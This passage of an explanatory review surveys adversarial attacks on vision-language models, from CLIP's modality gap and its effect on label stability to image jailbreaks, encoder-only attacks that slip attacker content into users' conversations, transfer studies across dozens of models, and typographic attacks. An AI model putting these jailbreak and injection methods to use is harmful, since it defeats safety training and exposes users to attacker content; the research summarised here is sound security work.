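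The viewers in the experiment faced only transferred attacks, which is a problem for using human vision as proof. Researchers judge networks by white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network, and nobody has been able to mount one on a person. A network tested only with transferred attacks would look more robust than it is. Human vision is therefore decent evidence that pictures contain enough stable information to resist small changes, but weak evidence that any system could withstand a white-box attack. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that if brains turn out to be fooled as well, security research should perhaps shift from making models robust to "designing systems that are secure despite including non-robust machine learning components".

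## Measurements of the shared embedding space

The theorems do not rule out a model that withstands small changes to natural images, so researchers have looked for structural flaws that might explain why existing models fail. One possible flaw is the modality gap, the separation between image vectors and text vectors in the shared embedding space of CLIP and similar models.

### The gap between images and captions

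In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described and named the gap. They ran 5,000 photographs and their captions through CLIP, which scales every vector to length 1, and averaged the image vectors and the caption vectors separately. The two averages were 0.82 apart, compared with 1.41 for two vectors of length 1 at right angles. The researchers also found the gap in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

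Sharma and Saxena (2026) tested several CLIP and SigLIP encoders in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* and found that a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. A vector's position along that direction was enough to tell whether it came from an image or a text.

### How training could leave a gap

The gap exists before training starts. An untrained network maps almost all its inputs to vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the outputs of an untrained image network. CLIP's two encoders start from different random weights, so their outputs begin as two narrow cones pointing in different directions, even if both encoders receive the same data.

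*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains why training doesn't close the gap between image and text embeddings. CLIP's loss is lowest when every image has the same embedding as its caption. But the loss is already close to zero once each image is clearly nearer to its own caption than to any other, which can happen while the gap remains. The gradient is then also close to zero, so further training does little to narrow the gap.

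In their account, training first flattens each cluster along the gap. Each image distributes a total weight of 1 over the captions in the batch, with more going to nearer captions. Let S_i be the total weight that caption i receives from all the images, which averages 1 across captions. The loss pulls the caption towards its own image and pushes it away from the others, and along the gap the push wins when S_i is above 1. For tight clusters that are far apart,

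$$S_i \approx 1 + \frac{2}{\tau}\,(\mu_{\text{img}}-\mu_{\text{txt}})\cdot(t_i-\mu_{\text{txt}})$$

where t_i is the caption's vector, the two μ's are the averages of the images and the captions, and τ is the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the weights favour near captions. A caption on the side facing the images has S_i above 1 and retreats. One at the back has S_i below 1 and moves forward. The images do the same, so both clusters lose their thickness in this direction.

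The second phase begins once all captions share one position along the gap and all images share another. If every S_i then equals 1, and the same holds for the images, the pull and push along the gap cancel exactly. Training can then move the vectors only in the other directions, where it lines up each image with its caption. This leaves a constant gap at right angles to both clusters.

Chowers and colleagues confirmed the starting condition in 50 random initialisations of CLIP, where the two clusters were much further apart than they were wide. The second phase depends on S_i staying at 1. It stayed approximately at 1 in their simulations, but these moved the vectors directly instead of training encoders, so they are weaker evidence about CLIP itself.

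The gap between image and caption vectors has at least three rival explanations. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, attribute it to dimension collapse, in which images and captions each use only part of the available dimensions and the two parts lie at an angle. They prove that without this collapse there is no gap at the lowest possible loss, even if each type of vector stays within a cone. Chowers and colleagues respond with simulations in which vectors spread equally over all dimensions ended up with a gap, while fully collapsed ones ended up without one. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Yi and colleagues describe the lowest point of the loss, whereas Chowers and colleagues describe training, which may stop before reaching that point.

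Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, think the main cause of the gap is that captions contain much less information than images. A caption might mention only the dog in a photograph of a dog on a beach at sunset, and the image encoder has no information about which details the caption will include. They trained models on artificial images whose captions mentioned more or fewer attributes, and concluded that this imbalance drives the gap. A gap also appeared when they started training without one, which the initial cones can't explain. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a similar result from an idealised test and attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, which uses matched and mismatched pairs.

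The origin of the gap is therefore unsettled, but nothing suggests that the gap is unavoidable. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) describes a training objective that closes it.

### Why a gap can make labels less stable

CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", and choosing the nearest. Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that this choice stays the same when somebody adds noise to the captions' vectors:

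$$\mathrm{Rob} = \Pr_{x,\,\xi}\big[\mathrm{NN}(x,\,T) = \mathrm{NN}(x,\,T+\xi)\big]$$

Here x is the vector of a randomly chosen image, T the set of caption vectors, ξ the random noise and NN the nearest caption. This measures whether labels are consistent under noise, not whether they are correct, so a classifier that gave every image the same label regardless of noise would score 100%.

Two theorems apply when the gap between the image and caption clusters is at right angles to both. By the first, moving the images towards the captions along the gap raises robustness, provided the noise averages to zero and is equally strong in all directions. By the second, closing the gap this way leaves every image's nearest caption unchanged when there is no noise, so ordinary accuracy stays the same.

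In a two-dimensional example, the "dog" caption lies at +1 and the "frog" caption at −1 on a horizontal axis. An image lies at 0.5 along that axis and at height g above it, where g is the gap between image and caption embeddings. The squared distances from the image are 0.25 + g² to "dog" and 2.25 + g² to "frog". The gap adds g² to both, so the image is labelled "dog" however large the gap is.

Now add noise along the gap that moves "dog" down by e, away from the image, and "frog" up by e, towards it. The squared distances become 0.25 + (g + e)² and 2.25 + (g − e)². The label flips when the first exceeds the second:

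$$4ge > 2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e > \frac{1}{2g}$$

| Gap g | Opposite caption noise that can flip the label | Sideways shift of the image that flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 0.125 | more than 0.5 |
| 1 | more than 0.5 | more than 0.5 |
| 0 | no amount | more than 0.5 |

The noise tilts the boundary between "dog" and "frog", which moves it most at points far from the captions. With noise in all directions, the typical effect on the comparison is proportional to the image's distance from the midpoint between the captions. Closing a gap of 4 reduces that distance from about 4.03 to 0.5, which cuts the noise's effect to about an eighth and leaves the margin between the two captions unchanged.

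### Tests with noise, rounding and new wording

In real models the gap isn't exactly at right angles to the captions. Chowers and colleagues therefore compute the vector between the two averages, remove any part that lies in the directions in which the captions vary, and shift the captions by what remains. This needs no retraining. If most of the gap lies in those directions, the shift is short and helps little. For such cases they offer a looser version that closes more of the gap but reduces accuracy somewhat.

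In the main experiment, the researchers added random noise to the text vectors of several published models, 100 times for each setting. As they closed the gap between image and text vectors, labels became steadily more consistent, both in image classification and in multiple-choice questions about pictures, and accuracy without noise hardly changed. Widening the gap made labels less consistent. Closing it also made CLIP models more consistent when the researchers rounded the image and text vectors to a few levels, as a company might do to save storage.

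Rewording is a more realistic disturbance. Chowers and colleagues report that replacing one caption template with another can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. They swapped the correct answers in a visual question set for other acceptable answers and replaced the wrong ones with random answers to other questions. Closing the gap raised accuracy under these changes. But they also found that rewording moves the text vectors in a consistent direction almost perpendicular to the gap, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. In the example above, moving the captions horizontally has the same effect whatever the gap, so the improvement needs some other explanation. The experiment also tests more than rewording, because the new wrong answers were random.

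Closing the gap without the correction for right angles is riskier. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the images' average position along the gap direction from every image, using three encoders and five datasets. This changed 27.07% of predictions and lowered accuracy from 60.71% to 58.65%. About 7.8% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, while the other changed predictions went from one wrong label to another. The captions evidently differed in position along this direction, so removing the offset favoured some classes over others.

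### Studies that find the gap harmless or useful

Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's fairness and its classification accuracy on several tasks by changing the size of the gap between image and text embeddings. A wider gap was sometimes better, and they doubted that having no gap was desirable. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better. They attributed this to confounding factors such as model size, because after controlling for these factors they found that smaller gaps were associated with better performance.

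But closing the gap in a finished model didn't bring the hoped-for improvement. Setting the dimensions responsible for most of the gap to zero sharply reduced performance, which only partly recovered as more dimensions were removed. One reason is that images and texts arrange the same classes differently. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours once by image vectors and once by text vectors. On most datasets, about half of all pairs of neighbours were in the opposite order, which is what two unrelated rankings would produce. Describing the embeddings as two matching clusters separated by a constant vector is therefore only an approximation.

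Sharma and Saxena argue that the gap is "neither inherently beneficial nor harmful", because its effect depends on how a system uses the vectors. In a search over a mixed collection of images and texts, the gap made the models rank everything of the query's own type first, so the matching item of the other type almost never appeared near the top. Removing the gap direction raised a ranking score from 0.0002 to 0.2160, on a scale of 0 to 1, but it worsened ordinary searches from text to images and from images to text.

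These findings show that closing the gap has drawbacks in some applications. They don't refute Chowers and colleagues, who claim greater consistency under noise rather than better accuracy. All of these studies concern systems that compare vectors directly, and Sharma and Saxena note that their account doesn't extend directly to models that generate text, such as LLaVA.

### An attacker who changes the image

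Chowers and colleagues tested random noise rather than worst-case changes, so their results don't establish resistance to an attacker. The noise in the main experiments also affects the captions, which the developer usually chooses, while an attacker typically controls the image.

The second theorem implies that closing the gap gives no protection in that case. It covers every possible image vector, including those of altered images. If an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that its nearest caption is "frog", then "frog" is still the nearest caption after the gap is closed. The last column of the table also shows this, since a sideways shift of just over 0.5 flips the label at any gap. If the captions are unaltered, closing the gap doesn't change which image attacks succeed. A model *trained* to have no gap might behave differently because its encoders would also differ, but the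 theorem doesn't cover such a model.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures more directly what an attacker can do, by examining the set of all images that CLIP confidently matches to a given caption. Photographs usually reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple matching caption, and random static reaches about 0.25. The researchers counted a match as confident if its similarity passed 0.6. To collect many such images, they repeatedly started from random static and used gradients to change the pixels until the similarity passed that threshold.

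They then measured how many directions these images varied in, using the participation ratio. This ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and the full number of dimensions if the variation is equal in all of them. It was over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 for these images at 224 by 224 pixels, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of scene. A caption of random letters gave practically the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". In the previous section's terms, the regions that CLIP assigns to captions are not localized, although photographs may be.

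The starting points probably account for part of this figure, because the search began from static that already varied in every direction and stopped as soon as an image passed the threshold. Even so, very many starting points lead to an image that CLIP matches to almost any caption. The modality gap evidently does not prevent this, since the optimised images were twice as similar to the caption as real photographs usually are.

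However, the shared space doesn't seem to be the cause, because Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary image classifiers, which have no text encoder. For a standard ImageNet network, the figure was over 130,000 out of 150,528. Across 18 classifiers, those with lower figures tended to be more robust, though even the most robust had a figure far above that for natural images. This suggests a general problem in how networks, including CLIP, learn to process images.

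### Encoder, alignment or language model

If a weakness lay mainly in one component, developers could replace or retrain it. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) looked for weak points in the linear layers of three complete vision-language models: Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches the input in some directions and shrinks it in others, by factors called singular values. In a near-null direction the factor is close to zero, so the layer removes almost everything the input contains in that direction.

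Outside the attention layers, 24.9% of Qwen's linear layers, 27.7% of LLaVA's and 12.2% of Gemma's had a smallest singular value below 0.001. The researchers then built a white-box attack that changes an image so that the model's internal vectors turn towards the directions with these small singular values and the later layers lose information about the picture. They tested it on 100 photographs, asking each model what the image showed. The changes ranged from about half a brightness step to 1.3 steps. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so a real attacker would have to round the smallest changes, which might weaken the attack.

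On Qwen, with a budget of about 0.8 steps, the word overlap between the answers before and after the attack fell to 0.057, on a scale where 1 means identical. The best of six existing attacks lowered it to 0.239. Steering towards the most strongly amplified directions did much less damage. An existing attack that didn't aim for near-null directions also moved vectors towards them in some layers, which suggests that these directions play a part in attacks generally.

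The proportion of layers with near-null directions doesn't predict how vulnerable a model is. The paper links Qwen's large losses to its having the highest proportion, but the paper's own table gives LLaVA a higher one. It also links Gemma's lower proportion to the new attack's small advantage over older attacks on that model. Yet at the largest budget, Gemma's answers overlapped with the originals by only 0.221, slightly less than LLaVA's 0.236. The new attack's advantage on Gemma was small because older attacks already damaged it almost as much.

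The study also doesn't locate the weakness in one component. The researchers tried layers from the image encoder, the fusion module and the language model, and kept those that made the attack strongest. The near-null directions belong to individual layers, not to the shared embedding space, so changing the modality gap wouldn't remove them. The paper suggests that limiting their influence during training might help, but its experiments test only the attack.

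*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* tests whether CLIP's image side or text side is more fragile by attacking each separately on memes that the model must classify as hateful or not. It measures performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful memes the model finds with the share of memes it flags that are hateful.

| Input under attack | F1 after a one-step attack | F1 after a repeated attack |
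|---|---|---|
| None | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Both | 62.60 | 61.12 |

The text attacks did slightly more damage than the image attacks in both columns, so these scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the image side is consistently weaker. The paper also reports that image attacks moved the embeddings further, but that needn't matter if both attacks harm the final classification equally. Any such comparison depends on how much the attacker may change each input, and there is no common unit for a brightness step and an altered word. Attacking both sides together added little damage, so the two attacks seem to have affected many of the same memes.

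Changing the image encoder while keeping the text side the same gives better evidence about the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) aligned several adversarially trained image encoders with CLIP's text vectors. Under attacks of up to 1/255, encoders with large-scale adversarial training were more robust than those adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. Robustness therefore depends at least partly on how the encoder was trained. The larger-scale encoders had also learned from image-text pairs, which may have made them easier to align with CLIP, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the encoder from that of the alignment.

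## Attack experiments with optimised images, and whether they transfer

Attack experiments measure how often an altered image makes a complete model misbehave. Since 2023, researchers with white-box access have usually succeeded. Without it, success rates have ranged from almost zero to over 80%, depending on which parts of the target model the researchers could inspect and what they wanted the image to do.

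### The first jailbreak images

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used both text attacks and image attacks to try to make models write a particular offensive word or short phrase. In the text experiments, the attacker could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation. Two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, succeeded in 0% to 8% of cases on Vicuna, a language model trained against toxic output. The image attacks, which used white-box access, succeeded in 100% of cases on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model built on Vicuna.

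The researchers set no tight limit on the change to the image, but they recorded its size as a straight-line distance. Attacks on LLaVA needed an average distance of 0.86, and attacks on the other models needed 2.5 to 3.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.86 in a 224 by 224 image is only about half a brightness step per value. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the other models' distances were about 3 to 4.5 times LLaVA's.

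The test of success was lenient. An answer counted as toxic if it contained the target word, even if the model then took the insult back. Making a model swear is also easier than making it help with any harmful request.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* tested whether a single optimised image could make MiniGPT-4 comply with a range of harmful instructions. The researchers optimised the image to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then showed it alongside 40 harmful instructions, many unrelated to those sentences, and checked by hand how often the model complied. For comparison, they optimised a piece of text for the same purpose.

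| Shown with the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised image, budget 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, no limit | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

None of the 66 sentences concerned violent crime, so the image evidently did more than make the model repeat them. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and violence when given an ordinary picture, so its safeguards were weak before the attack. The researchers also attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had more extensive safety training. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the attack raised the share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 52.3%.

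### Continuous pixels and discrete words

Both papers attribute the difference to pixels being continuous and tokens being discrete. Gradients work badly on text because replacing a token changes the input vector a lot, so the gradient at the old token poorly predicts the loss at the new one.

An image also gives an attacker far more options than text does. MiniGPT-4 represents a picture with 32 tokens, so *Visual Adversarial Examples* compares images with texts of 32 words. It counts about 10^362,507 possible images of 224 by 224 pixels, but only 10^128 possible texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Limiting the change in each pixel value to 16/255 of the full range still leaves about 10^228,000 images. The text search in the table above took roughly 12 times as much computation as the image search and still produced a weaker attack.

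These comparisons show that text was harder to search, not that it was safe. Carlini and colleagues tested the search methods on problems known to have solutions. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, an older language model, produce a very unlikely next token, then checked whether ARCA and GBDA could find any such text. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems, or 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1%, or 9.5% with the extra tokens. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that it was robust.

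Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would work on text-only models too. The same year, Zou and colleagues published GCG, a method for finding text strings that jailbreak a model when added to a harmful request. They built the strings on open models, and some also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

Because image tokens don't have to match any word, some harmful inputs might also be reachable only through an image. The 2023 experiments don't show how much of the gap between image and text attacks comes from this and how much from text being harder to search. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* warns that better search methods could narrow the gap. If images are mainly an easier way to reach a weakness in the language model, blocking image attacks would leave that weakness open to better text attacks.

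### Attacks that need only the image encoder

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, attacked two open models with access only to CLIP's image encoder, not to the language models. They altered harmless-looking images until CLIP's vectors for them closely matched its vectors for a picture of a forbidden subject, then paired each image with a vaguely worded question. Three volunteers, who didn't see the inputs, judged the answers. The best version of the attack succeeded in 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

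When the researchers instead optimised an image to match the vector of a written phrase, they succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. They attribute this to the modality gap. An image vector pushed towards the text region ends up far from where image vectors normally lie, and the rest of the model probably can't interpret it. The researchers could avoid this problem by matching the vector of another picture.

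Shayegani and colleagues also tested images that a third party might slip into somebody else's conversation. The user asked for something ordinary, such as a cover letter, and the altered image was meant to insert the attacker's content into the answer. This worked in up to 81% of attempts on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, averaged over three tasks. They attribute LLaMA-Adapter V2's lower rates to its weaker ability to understand images and follow instructions, not to a safer design, which suggests that improving a model can make such attacks more effective.

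A short argument shows why the attacker doesn't need the language model. Let v be the encoder, x′ the altered image, x* the target picture and t the user's text, and let g stand for everything after the encoder. If the encoder's outputs match exactly, then

$$v(x') = v(x^*) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; g(v(x'),t) = g(v(x^*),t)$$

This holds for every g, so one image would work on any product that uses the same encoder unchanged, whatever projector and language model follow it. The equation also means that the altered image can achieve only what the target picture would achieve if the attacker showed it openly, so the attacker gains only concealment. A model that refuses the request when it is given the target picture would also refuse it when given the altered one.

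An exact match is hard to reach when the image must stay close to a given photograph. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested this on four newer open models, with full access to each model's encoder. The researchers paired each of 1,000 photographs with another at random, altered the first to match the second, and asked the model to describe the result. A separate language model judged whether the description fitted the second photograph. In another test, they tried only to make the description wrong.

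| Model | Wrong description, budget 0.05 | Chosen description, budget 0.05 | Chosen description, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

A budget of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps. A budget of 0.20 is 51, which most people would notice. The attackers could nearly always spoil the description, but on most of the models they usually couldn't choose what replaced it. The test is hard because the pairs are random, so an attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Shayegani and colleagues could also start from a white background or random noise, which gave them more freedom than altering a photograph within a fixed budget.

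The encoders contain only 1.6% to 18% of these models' parameters, so the attack takes little compute. Zini and colleagues note that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version they tested. In principle, an image optimised on the small model's encoder should affect the large model too, though they didn't test this.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

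Attackers without access to any part of the target model depend on transfer. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* found some evidence that this works. An image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic answers from InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, from 34.2% to 57.5%. On LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat, the share rose from 9.2% to 17.9%. The researchers reported the strongest of several images for each pair of models, so these figures are at the high end of their results.

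A much larger study found very little transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. The models combined several image encoders with several language models, only some of which had safety training. The researchers looked for an image that would make a model give useful answers to harmful requests in general, and used another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to score the answers.

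An image optimised to jailbreak one model always succeeded on that model, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the model had safety training. It had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in no more steps than a single model required, but failed on every model outside the group.

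Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where transfer should be easier, using models that started from identical weights:

- **Extra training data.** An image built on one model raised the harmfulness score of three others, which had the same training data plus some more, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.
- **Longer training.** An image built on a model after one pass through the training data became less effective as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
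- **A different training schedule.** One model's developers had trained the projector first and then the projector and language model together. Images built on a model with a single training stage had no effect on it.

An image optimised on eight such close relatives transferred almost completely to a ninth, except when the ninth was the model with two training stages. An attacker can therefore succeed without the target's weights, but needs several near-copies of the target. Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to find transferable attacks despite serious efforts, but they stress that they don't claim such attacks are impossible.

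### A possible explanation

Jailbreak images hardly transfer between vision-language models, which is surprising because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers and GCG's strings transfer between language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers depends on where it enters the model. Two models can give the same answers while storing information differently internally, so an attack on the input works on both, but an attack on one model's internal vectors is unlikely to work on the other.

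They show this for a simple network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and computes its output as w·φ(x), where w is a fixed vector of weights. A second network stores the same information in rotated coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotations cancel:

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

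Both networks give the same output for every input, so any altered input that fools one also fools the other.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·(Qδ). If δ may have a length of at most ε, the strongest attack on the first network points along w, so that δ = εw/‖w‖. It changes the first output by ε‖w‖ and the second by ε w·(Qw)/‖w‖. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio:

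$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A ratio of 1 means that the attack does as much damage to the second network as to the first. At 0 it does none, and a negative ratio means that it pushes the second output the opposite way.

If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R is one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in H dimensions. As with a point's height above the equator, R has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1/√H. With many dimensions, R is close to normally distributed, and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Therefore

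$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have a width of H = 4,096. The formula then gives 0.0125, so on average an attack does about 1.2% as much damage to the second network as to the first. A typical attack would have to be about 80 times larger to do equal damage, and it would still push in the wrong direction half of the time. By the paper's bound, fewer than one random rotation in 300 million gives a ratio of 10% or more in either direction.

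### Why an image might count as an internal attack

The derivation seems to predict that image attacks should transfer, because an image is an input. Gupta and colleagues reply that whether an image counts as an input depends on which part of the system is considered. The language model at the end of the chain was trained to process text, and it receives the picture as a set of vectors from the projector. For the language model, an altered image resembles direct interference with its internal vectors.

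This is an analogy, and the derivation doesn't prove it. Its first half requires two models to give the same output for every possible image. Two vision-language models may agree about ordinary photographs but disagree completely about optimised noise. Two image classifiers may do the same, yet noise often transfers between them. The explanation therefore depends on experiments showing that vision-language models differ more in how they process images than classifiers do.

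In the first experiments, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. Noise added to the pixels worked on classifiers they hadn't attacked about as well as on those they had, or slightly less well. Noise added to the vectors inside the network worked on the attacked classifiers but rarely on others. However, noise added at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much there.

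For language models, the researchers optimised 80 vectors to place before a harmful request, without requiring the vectors to correspond to words. The eight models came from different developers and were grouped by vector width so that the same attack would fit every model in a group. The vectors mostly failed on models other than the one they were optimised against, but they transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. The attack was unstable and sometimes failed on its own target, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

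The paper's two measures of similarity between models support the rotation argument more strongly than the paper states. The fine-tuned versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, while models from different developers scored below 0.05. On centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations, some of the unrelated pairs also scored as high as 0.99. Two models can therefore organise the same information almost identically, yet an internal attack on one can fail on the other because their coordinates point in different directions.

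The experiments on vision-language models are harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues used 16 models from Prismatic, a family of open models that also supplied most of the models in the 2024 study. They optimised strings of text on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and were generally higher when the tested model had the same language model as those used for optimisation. This confirms that text attacks can transfer between these models. But the models received no image, so this was in effect a test of their language models.

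In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues optimised the vectors that leave the projector instead of the pixels, and these vectors did transfer to other models. They argue that for an image attack to transfer, it must enter at a point where the models' representations are similar enough. They conclude that the language models are alike enough to share the attack, but the projectors prevent image attacks from transferring. When they compared the vectors for ordinary pictures just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors.

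A user of a real product can upload a picture but can't insert vectors after the projector. So an attacker would need one picture that each model's own encoder and projector would turn into harmful vectors, and this experiment didn't produce one.

### How the conflicting reports fit together

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, report that a single image can transfer across models. They tested each of four models with an image optimised on the other three. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests, for the version of the attack that was strongest with white-box access.

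| Target model | No attack | Image built on the other three | Universal text string | Image built on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 2.1 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9 | 5.0 | 23.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4 | 2.1 | 40.1 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 87.3 |

The attack clearly transferred only to LLaVA, which already gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of the requests without an attack. On the other three models, the transferred image had little or no effect. A simpler version of the attack gave similar results, with unsafe answers to 31.4% of requests on LLaVA and 2.3% to 5.0% on the others. The data are therefore much more consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues than the paper's summary suggests.

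The fourth column shows that a GCG-type text string, designed to work on many models, did better than the transferred image on all four. Images are the easier route for an attacker with white-box access, but text seems to be easier without it, at least for jailbreaks meant to work on any request. For this type of attack, models whose weights are secret may therefore already meet the modest standard for a fix, which is that images give an attacker no advantage over text.

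The goal of the attack probably explains some of the other differences. Gupta and colleagues note that most reports of successful transfer involve less demanding attacks. Some aim for generally toxic language, as in the 2023 transfer results, some aim for one particular output, and others use pictures with recognisable content instead of noise. A general jailbreak has to override the model's training for every harmful request, which may require a pattern that works on only one model. The paper leaves open which of these differences matters most.

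The attacks through shared encoders don't contradict the failures to transfer, because the attacker has the exact encoder that the target uses. Sharing an encoder made no difference in the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, perhaps because they optimised their images through the whole model. Nothing kept the encoder's output close to that of a natural picture, so the resulting vectors could exploit peculiarities of one projector and one language model. Shayegani and colleagues instead imitated the vectors of a real picture, which every model with that encoder has learned to interpret. This explanation fits both results, but running both attacks on the same set of models would test it properly.

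### Closed models and models trained on several inputs

None of these transfer experiments tested optimised noise on a current closed model, and most of the open models had at most about 13 billion parameters. Their implications for a closed model depend on what the attacker can obtain. If the company uses an unmodified public encoder, the attacker already has everything needed for the attack of Shayegani and colleagues. Retraining the encoder would make it match the attacker's copy less closely, and keeping it private would deny the attacker its gradients.

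A company that publishes several models closely related to its product would give attackers the kind of near-copies that allowed almost complete transfer in the 2024 study. If the product's weights leak, the white-box results apply, except to the extent that robust training changes those results. The protection that comes from attacks failing to transfer therefore depends partly on secrecy. An attacker can also send many queries to a closed model and adjust the input after each answer. Gupta and colleagues state that this can produce a jailbreak for a single request, but that no such method had yet produced general jailbreaks for the largest models.

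They also raise the possibility of defending models by randomly reordering their weights, so that internal attacks no longer match them. Their derivation shows that this wouldn't stop an altered image, because every attack on a model's inputs still works if the reordering leaves the model's answers unchanged.

Models trained on images and text from the start have no borrowed encoder to attack. Gupta and colleagues believe that most of the largest models now have this design, although companies rarely publish enough to confirm it. The paper's experiments covered only models with a separate encoder and projector. For models trained on both from the start, it cites a 2024 study by Rando and colleagues, who found that jailbreak images transferred poorly between Chameleon models. Gupta and colleagues guess that these models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not measure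 this.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that language models come to represent text in similar ways, while each vision-language model of the older design learns its own fragile way of representing pictures. If they are right, jailbreak images fail to transfer because the models' image processing is immature. The researchers also cite work suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. Jailbreak images might then start to transfer between models, as text strings already do, and the failures of 2024 would be a poor guide to later models.

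## Words in images and requests moved out of text

Attacks that use legible words or move a request out of text need neither hidden noise nor access to the model's weights.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

In 2005, neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that each responded to one famous person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether people saw a photograph of her, a drawing or her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar artificial neurons in CLIP. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Another responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The researchers called these multimodal neurons and considered them a natural result of training the model to match images with captions, since the image side has to represent the same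 concepts as the text side.

They suspected that a written word could activate such a neuron strongly enough to override the object in the picture. When they put handwritten labels on household objects, CLIP often gave the word on the label instead of the object's name. This is called a typographic attack. OpenAI's post announcing the research, *multimodal neurons*, notes that it requires only pen and paper.

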